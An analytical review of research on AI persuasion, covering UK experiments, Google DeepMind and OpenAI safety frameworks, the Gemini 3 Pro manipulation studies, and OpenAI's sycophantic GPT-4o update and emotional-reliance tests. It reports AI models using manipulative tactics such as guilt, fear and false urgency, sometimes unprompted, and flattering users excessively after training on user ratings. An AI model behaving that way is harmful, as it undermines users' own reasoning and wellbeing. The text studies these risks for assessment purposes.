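The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

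Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers made some AI models wait about 92 seconds and aim for replies of debater length. The models were bad at following a word limit, so the researchers set a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If they want 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model meets it.

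The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's claims per conversation had dropped from about 37 to about 12, and participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how well it understood them. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came mainly from producing more material, not from special insight into people. However, the test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects.

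The typed format also matters, because canvassers probably got most of their experience from talking to people, and the website stopped them from pasting in prepared answers or writing while they waited for a reply. The experiment doesn't show who would be more persuasive on a doorstep or over the phone.

### Donations and petitions

People may change a rating without being willing to act on it. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' effect, though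 the sums were very small.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 participants. A participant counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

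Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. If a hypothetical 20% of the control group signed, an effect of 19.7 points would mean that about 40% signed after talking to the AI. But the control group talked about unrelated subjects such as recycling, and no group read a leaflet about the petition. Some of the effect may therefore come from learning about the cause and having it fresh in mind, which a leaflet could also achieve.

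Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue changed opinions most but came last of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies came first, at 23.7 points. Opinions moved most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among people who did. Campaigners are familiar with this difference and use one kind of message to win people over and another to get supporters to vote.

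Hackenburg and colleagues argue that research on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18, but with so few strategies, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation was 0.05, which is also imprecise. The second experiment's finding that using facts ranked last for increasing signing is more useful, because it means an assessor can't assume that the most persuasive chatbot in an opinion survey would also be the best at getting people to act.

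### Would it work outside a paid survey?

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that the participants were paid. In the 2025 study they could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so the money alone didn't keep them reading, though it did bring them to the conversation. In the contest with the debaters, the typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. At the AI's usual reply length, that means reading about 1,800 words of political argument, which few people would do for a campaign message on their phone. The later studies used the same paid website, so the objection applies to them too.

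Reach can matter more than persuasive skill. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters (an invented figure) to hold one such conversation, and that it moves their opinion by 12.9 points. Averaged over all voters, opinion moves by

0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points

If one campaign's chatbot were half as persuasive as another's but reached ten times as many people, it would move average opinion five times as far. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people talk to chatbots about politics and whether anyone can direct what those chatbots argue for.

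Another objection is that a single short conversation may have no lasting effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers no longer detected an effect from human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The small remaining effect of the AI makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect fades, a conversation on the eve of an election could have nearly its full effect, while one held the previous winter would have very little. None of these experiments tested the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot every week.

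Measuring petitions and donations partly addresses the complaint that survey ratings are not behaviour, but these actions required little of the participants, and none of the experiments recorded a vote. Stafford reports in *Language models are persuasive* that a related study by Lin and colleagues tested how AI conversations affected voters' preferences around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. This is closer to measuring an effect on votes, which is what worries people, but participants may not vote according to the preferences they state to researchers.

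In a real campaign, the other side also responds. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, so such warnings may weaken a persuasive chatbot without stopping it.

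*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which combines the results of many experiments, concludes that persuasiveness depends on the setting and that one-off messages may be less persuasive than conversations. The British experiments therefore do not show that AI is persuasive everywhere.

### What the official assessments say

The influence of the 2025 experiments is clearest in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the graph of persuasion against computing power and cite the study as evidence that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive. Overall, they judge that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, but that real-world evidence is limited. They note that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

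They use some of the numbers a little loosely. They tell policymakers that each tenfold increase in computing power may add around 1.8 points, but Hackenburg's team obtained that figure only for models whose final training it had done itself, in the same way for each. For models as companies release them, the estimate was close to zero and very uncertain, so 1.8 is a poor basis for forecasting how persuasive the next commercial model will be. The International AI Safety Report also lists the study's effect as 12 points, which is about what the best model achieved. The average across all conditions was 9.4.

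AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt, who worked on the experiments, were among the report's informal reviewers, and their co-author Helen Margetts was a senior adviser. These ties help explain how a study published in December could appear in the report the following February. They also mean that the report's assessment is not a fully independent check on the research.

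The assumption about microtargeting changed most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now says that training and prompting influence persuasion more than model size or personal data. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on personalisation mixed, because some studies found gains of about 3 points and others found little or nothing. Their wording is easier to defend, since AISI's figure comes from conversations in which every model could already adapt to the participant.

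Bengio and colleagues also report that attention has moved since January 2025 from the mass broadcasting of misleading content to subtler dangers, such as chatbots that flatter users or exploit their emotions. They link this shift to the rapid growth in the number of chatbot users and don't attribute it to the persuasion experiments.

Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the comparison with non-experts is out of date for typed conversations. The contests with debaters and canvassers, the petitions and the follow-up after several months all came later. An updated assessment would need a higher estimate of how persuasive AI is during a conversation and a lower estimate of how much of the effect lasts.

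Decisions that followed the experiments are harder to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers persuasion as one of three areas of societal impact, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will inform policy and guide work with developers, which is too general to count as a change. Company rules on manipulation developed separately.

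AISI has one small safeguard with a documented link to the research. It does not let its researchers share the full set of transcripts from the contests with debaters and canvassers. This is partly to protect privacy, but Hackenburg and colleagues also explain that someone could use conversations labelled with their effect on opinions to train a more persuasive model, and they cite the 2025 experiments in support.

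## Manipulation in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list. The companies differed over how to treat a harm that builds up slowly across many people and is hard to measure before a model is released.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

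The first version of OpenAI's safety framework had a category for persuasion. A model would reach its highest level, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category and set five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
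- Measurable: capability evaluations can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without specifying which criteria they fail. The most likely ones are severity and the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. It is hard to describe how a persuasive chatbot would kill thousands of people, and changes of opinion in the political experiments mostly faded within months. But an election result stands even if voters later return to their old views.

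OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It has published rules for its models' behaviour (the Model Spec), restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

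One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organisation found the decision reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release, and that the danger is vaguer than that of a model helping somebody make a biological weapon.

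In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also put the company's argument to its own model o3 and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a "research category". OpenAI had created these categories in the same revision for capabilities that fail the five criteria but deserve more study. This more modest demand is hard to argue against, because the difficulty of measuring persuasion is a reason to work on measuring it, and OpenAI made research categories of other poorly understood capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

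### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if people could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must happen over the course of conversations with the model and be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale".

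Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept this wording in April 2026 and still labelled the level "exploratory". The company explains that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, so it may substantially change both the level and how it assesses models against it. The same version introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch significant but less extreme risks sooner. The company set these for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A model that manipulated people to a significant but not severe degree would therefore not reach any level in the framework.

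For models that reach the manipulation level, Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It advises against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's last criterion concerns much the same features. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow, correctable harm is a reason not to track a capability, while Google DeepMind tracks manipulation and takes the slowness into account when it chooses safeguards.

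Flynn and colleagues write that the new level builds on the company's research into how AI manipulates people. This is one of the clearer cases in which work of this kind changed a company's risk assessment, because the company added a new harm to test for and credited the research. But the research that came first was conceptual. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues classified the ways AI could manipulate people and the harms that could follow. The large experiments came later and gave the company a way to test models against the level.

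### Manipulation, persuasion and harm

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make this classification measurable. They treat persuasion as any attempt to change what somebody believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates false beliefs. Coercion is a separate category because it removes options by force.

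A chatbot that persuades a man to buy life insurance by comparing the price with what his family would need is using rational persuasion. If it instead tells him that a good father would already have signed, it is manipulating him, even if the policy is a good one.

This is why Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The father in the example suffers process harm but not outcome harm.

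For process harm, the researchers count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. They look for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. For outcome harm, they measure how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, which they call efficacy.

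The second measure has a weakness. As its full name, "persuasive efficacy", suggests, it captures influence in general, and it doesn't show how much of that influence is manipulation. If somebody changes their mind after a conversation that contained both good evidence and an appeal to fear, the measure counts the change without showing which of the two caused it.

### Nine studies in three countries

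Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). They ran three studies in each country, one each on public policy, finance and health, after review by the company's ethics committee.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, people talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive or invent information. Conversations in both conditions lasted at least five exchanges. The control group read a set of cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading, not relative to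 no intervention.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and faced decisions about real money, or so they believed:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their choice, which they thought might double or halve.
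- In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of several days.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist. The researchers explained this at the end in a video and text, followed by a compulsory quiz.

The researchers report results as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 316 of 644 people who already leaned the model's way, or were neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its position after talking to the manipulative model. So did 99 of 588 who read the cards. The odds ratio is

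(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

where 328 and 489 are the people who did not move that far. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. It would be wrong to read 4.76 as "almost five times as likely", because the shares are 49% and 17%, a little under three times.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate and the second for the model given only a goal. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

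| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects on behaviour were mostly smaller than the effects on beliefs. Finance was the only subject in which talking to the AI clearly affected what people did with their money. 62% staked some of their bonus after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In the policy studies, about 15% donated, compared with 12% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

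In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's summary of the research, King (2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but 59% of people in the health studies strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 49% in finance. The health cards did almost as well as the model, at 58%. The researchers presented these cards as focus-group reviews, which may have convinced people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards for medical topics. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge both explanations, but their data can't separate them.

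Results also differed between India and Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and between Britain and the United States in five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons pool everybody in a country, including people who only read the cards. They show that participants in the three countries reacted differently to the exercise as a whole, but not that the AI's advantage over the cards was larger in one country than in another. Showing that would require separate odds ratios by country, which Akbulut and colleagues do not give. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a British result holds in India.

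### Frequent attempts and successful ones

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of the eight tactics, compared with 8.8% from the model given only a goal. Even the lower figure is worrying, because a model can manipulate without being told to, just because somebody wants it to win an argument.

When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in policy conversations, but it was not detectably better at changing people's minds. The instructions improved some of the results in finance and health. However, the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how much more often the model used them in the other two areas.

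Some tactics may backfire. Participants moved less towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about people's surroundings. These are correlations, so the model might, for instance, have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

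The counts are also less reliable than they look. Another AI model did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, agreement between the experts and the AI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed even less with ordinary people. Manipulation and forceful argument have no sharp boundary between them, so any count of manipulation depends on how it is defined.

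Counting manipulative replies is a cheap way to test a model before release, because a company doesn't have to recruit participants. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped such counts could replace trials with people if attempts reliably predicted success, but their data give little support for this. Simulated users are also a doubtful substitute. When an AI played the participant, the share of manipulative replies roughly doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without.

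### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Google DeepMind first used this method in a release decision in November 2025, four months before it published the nine studies. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a single study with 610 participants from Britain: 421 talked to a model that had instructions to persuade and a choice of manipulative tactics, and 189 read cards. The models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and was not near the lower "alert threshold", which serves as an early warning. It judged the model acceptable for release on manipulation and on the other risks in the report.

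The finding of no difference between the models is fairly weak. If about half of the 421 people talked to each model, the study could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points. The company also doesn't say where the alert threshold is, so readers can't check how far below it the model was.

Because the level concerns misuse, the company relied mainly on efficacy and treated the rise in manipulative replies as something to monitor. A person who wants to misuse a model also has to get it to cooperate. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. However, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined how readily models try to persuade people of extreme positions and found that GPT and Claude models had improved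 while Gemini had got worse.

It is less clear how often the company will repeat its human study. King calls these evaluations the foundation for how Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation, but she names only Gemini 3 Pro. The framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. The company has to repeat the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety, and it may use lighter, automated tests to decide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced a later version three months after Gemini 3 Pro. Under these rules, the company could release a new version based on an older model's human study. This would be reasonable if automated tests could detect a rise in manipulative power, but the nine studies give little reason to think that counting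 tactics can do so.

### From a small bonus to severe harm

Ethics committees would not let researchers talk people out of their savings, so the nine studies measured choices that could cost participants a few pounds at most. Many of those choices weren't harmful. In the finance studies, the model promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky one to others, and supporting or opposing a policy is not harmful in itself. The studies show that the model could shift people's choices in a direction it had been given, which is a precondition for harm.

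A simple calculation shows what else an assessor would need to know:

expected harm = N × d × h × L

Here N is the number of people who have such a conversation, d is the additional share who change their behaviour because of it, h is the share of those changes that hurt the person, and L is the average loss. The experiments provide an estimate only of d. Take 10 percentage points from the finance studies and invent the rest: a million conversations, half of the changes harmful, and an average loss of $2,000. The expected harm is

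1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $100 million

That is a serious fraud, but a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The result is very uncertain. People may be much more careful with $2,000 than with a £1 bonus, but someone who has come to trust a chatbot over months of conversation might be less careful than a study participant.

Google DeepMind bridges this gap with expert judgement. Its staff choose subjects where they consider severe harm most plausible, measure small effects there, and set the alert threshold below the critical level to leave a margin for error. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals could amount to a large harm to society, so a small effect is a useful warning sign. This is plausible for fraud, where losses add up, but less certain for politics, where opposing campaigns can partly cancel each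 other out. The Gemini 3 Pro report contains no calculation linking an odds ratio to severe harm, so the conclusion that the model is safe enough depends on a judgement that outsiders can't examine.

King writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to test audio, video and images, and models that act on their own. The company has released the materials from its existing studies, so anyone can repeat them.

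### The EU's Code and OpenAI's second framework

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Akbulut and colleagues read both texts as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that companies should also assess the process, since a model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe before release.

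The Code appeared in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind added its threshold. It may well have contributed to that decision, although Flynn and colleagues credit only the company's research. Other developers now cover the subject too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

The Code also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the Code and with a Californian law on advanced AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation among its four risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which can include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

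But the new framework does not commit OpenAI to testing whether its models can manipulate people. For the other three risks, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sorts models into tiers. For manipulation, it has no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations beforehand. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover persuasion, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

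OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because a company that watches its own systems might discover that somebody is running thousands of fake accounts, which a study of 610 volunteers can't reveal. However, records of what an account wrote don't show whether any reader changed their mind or lost money. An assessor who relied on monitoring alone could count the campaigns that OpenAI caught, but would have to guess how much harm they did.

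## Emotional dependence on chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, to its routine safety tests. Six months earlier, it had dropped persuasion, another effect on users, from its list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance in users since late 2024, but this research may not be why it added the test. Chatbot companies were also under pressure from press reports and lawsuits about users who had come to harm.

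### Three million conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of the subject, by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They had a language model check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for 25 emotional signs, such as a user who seemed lonely or a chatbot that called the user "sweetie". Nobody read the conversations. They focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to create stronger attachment than typing. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

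Most of the roughly 6,000 power users examined closely almost never showed a given sign. The tenth who showed it most did so regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at the average conversation would miss these people.

The researchers also put a short survey on the ChatGPT website and got 4,076 replies. Power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority in either group felt this way. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which is some evidence that the automated labels captured real attachment.

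Usage records can't show whether ChatGPT made anybody attached to it. A person going through a divorce might talk to it more and become lonelier because of the divorce, not the chatbot. An experiment could test whether the chatbot was the cause, but Phang and colleagues believed that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so they recruited volunteers.

### A month with ChatGPT

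*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trial, in which the two overlapping teams recruited 2,539 people and gave each a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 people (39%) finished, for which they received $100.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to a more expressive, engaging one. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence (such as distress at being without the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

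In simplified form, the main analysis was

final score = a + b × first score + c × condition + d × daily time

where c is the difference between one condition and another, and d shows how the final score varies with time spent on the chatbot. A minus sign in the table means a better outcome.

| Comparison | Assigned by chance? | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
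|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between conditions are statistically significant but very small. The largest, 0.11 points on emotional dependence, is about a seventh of the standard deviation between participants (0.73). The differences also contradict the researchers' expectation that a humanlike voice would create more attachment than text.

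Heavy users scored worse on every measure and also saw less of other people. Chatbot use may not have caused these differences, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have talked more. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations. Heavy use is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the trial doesn't show that using the chatbot less would help. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, an hour.

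Even the randomised comparisons need some care, because the condition affected how long people used the chatbot. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day when typing, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily time, so they in effect compared people who had spent equally long in different conditions. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjusted comparison leaves out that part of the harm. A company that wants to know the effect of giving users an engaging voice needs the unadjusted comparison.

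The high dropout rate is another weakness, because people who disliked one version of the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they couldn't see any attachment that formed in the first few days. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that went without one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

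### The update that flattered users

The trial paper is dated 25 March 2025. One month later, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

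OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, an example of what Irving and Askell warned about in 2019.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It did have research projects on emotional reliance, but admitted that these "haven't yet become part of the deployment process". OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, began withdrawing it three days later and called the release the wrong decision. Willison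 (2025), commenting on a technology blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' impressions.

An A/B test is normally a randomised trial on real users, so OpenAI was already running large human studies. But they measured whether people liked the model, which is a poor measure of whether the model is good for them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less flattering AI. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI ended up 1.04 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. A company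 that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore choose the sycophantic one.

The same researchers tested 11 AI models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In the journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The experiments recorded what people intended to do, so they don't show how many friendships a flattering chatbot damages.

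After the failed update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. The company attributed these changes in how it assesses risk to the failure, not to a study.

### Clinicians and a new safety test

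OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes clinicians' work on three subjects: emotional reliance, suicide and self-harm, and emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI was consulting more than 90 doctors by August 2025, and by October more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each kind of conversation and had outside experts review the guides. Clinicians also wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's replies.

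The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that a person is exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of the rest of their life. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The updated model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what other people give them, and asks why talking to it feels easier.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) gives the number of users as 800 million, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some people appear in more than one group.

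All these percentages are uncertain, because small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of a rare problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 in every million users are unhealthily attached, and that an automated check finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so the raw count would overstate the number of attached users by more than half. OpenAI acknowledges that its check produces false alarms and that its estimates may change substantially.

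The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. When two of them judged whether a reply was desirable, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take observed agreement of 74%. If each clinician finds half of all replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.48. If each finds only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and κ falls to 0.19. OpenAI described the agreement as fair. In either case, for a sizeable share of replies there was no settled professional opinion about what ChatGPT should have said.

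OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that an AI grader rated acceptable for the August version of GPT-5 and for the version released on 3 October.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
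| Self-harm, statements of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

### What the scores measure

OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models got wrong, so the low scores in August don't mean that ChatGPT was handling half of all emotional conversations badly. OpenAI also used its written guides both to train the new model and to judge it, which probably raised the new model's scores whether or not it had become better at handling these conversations.

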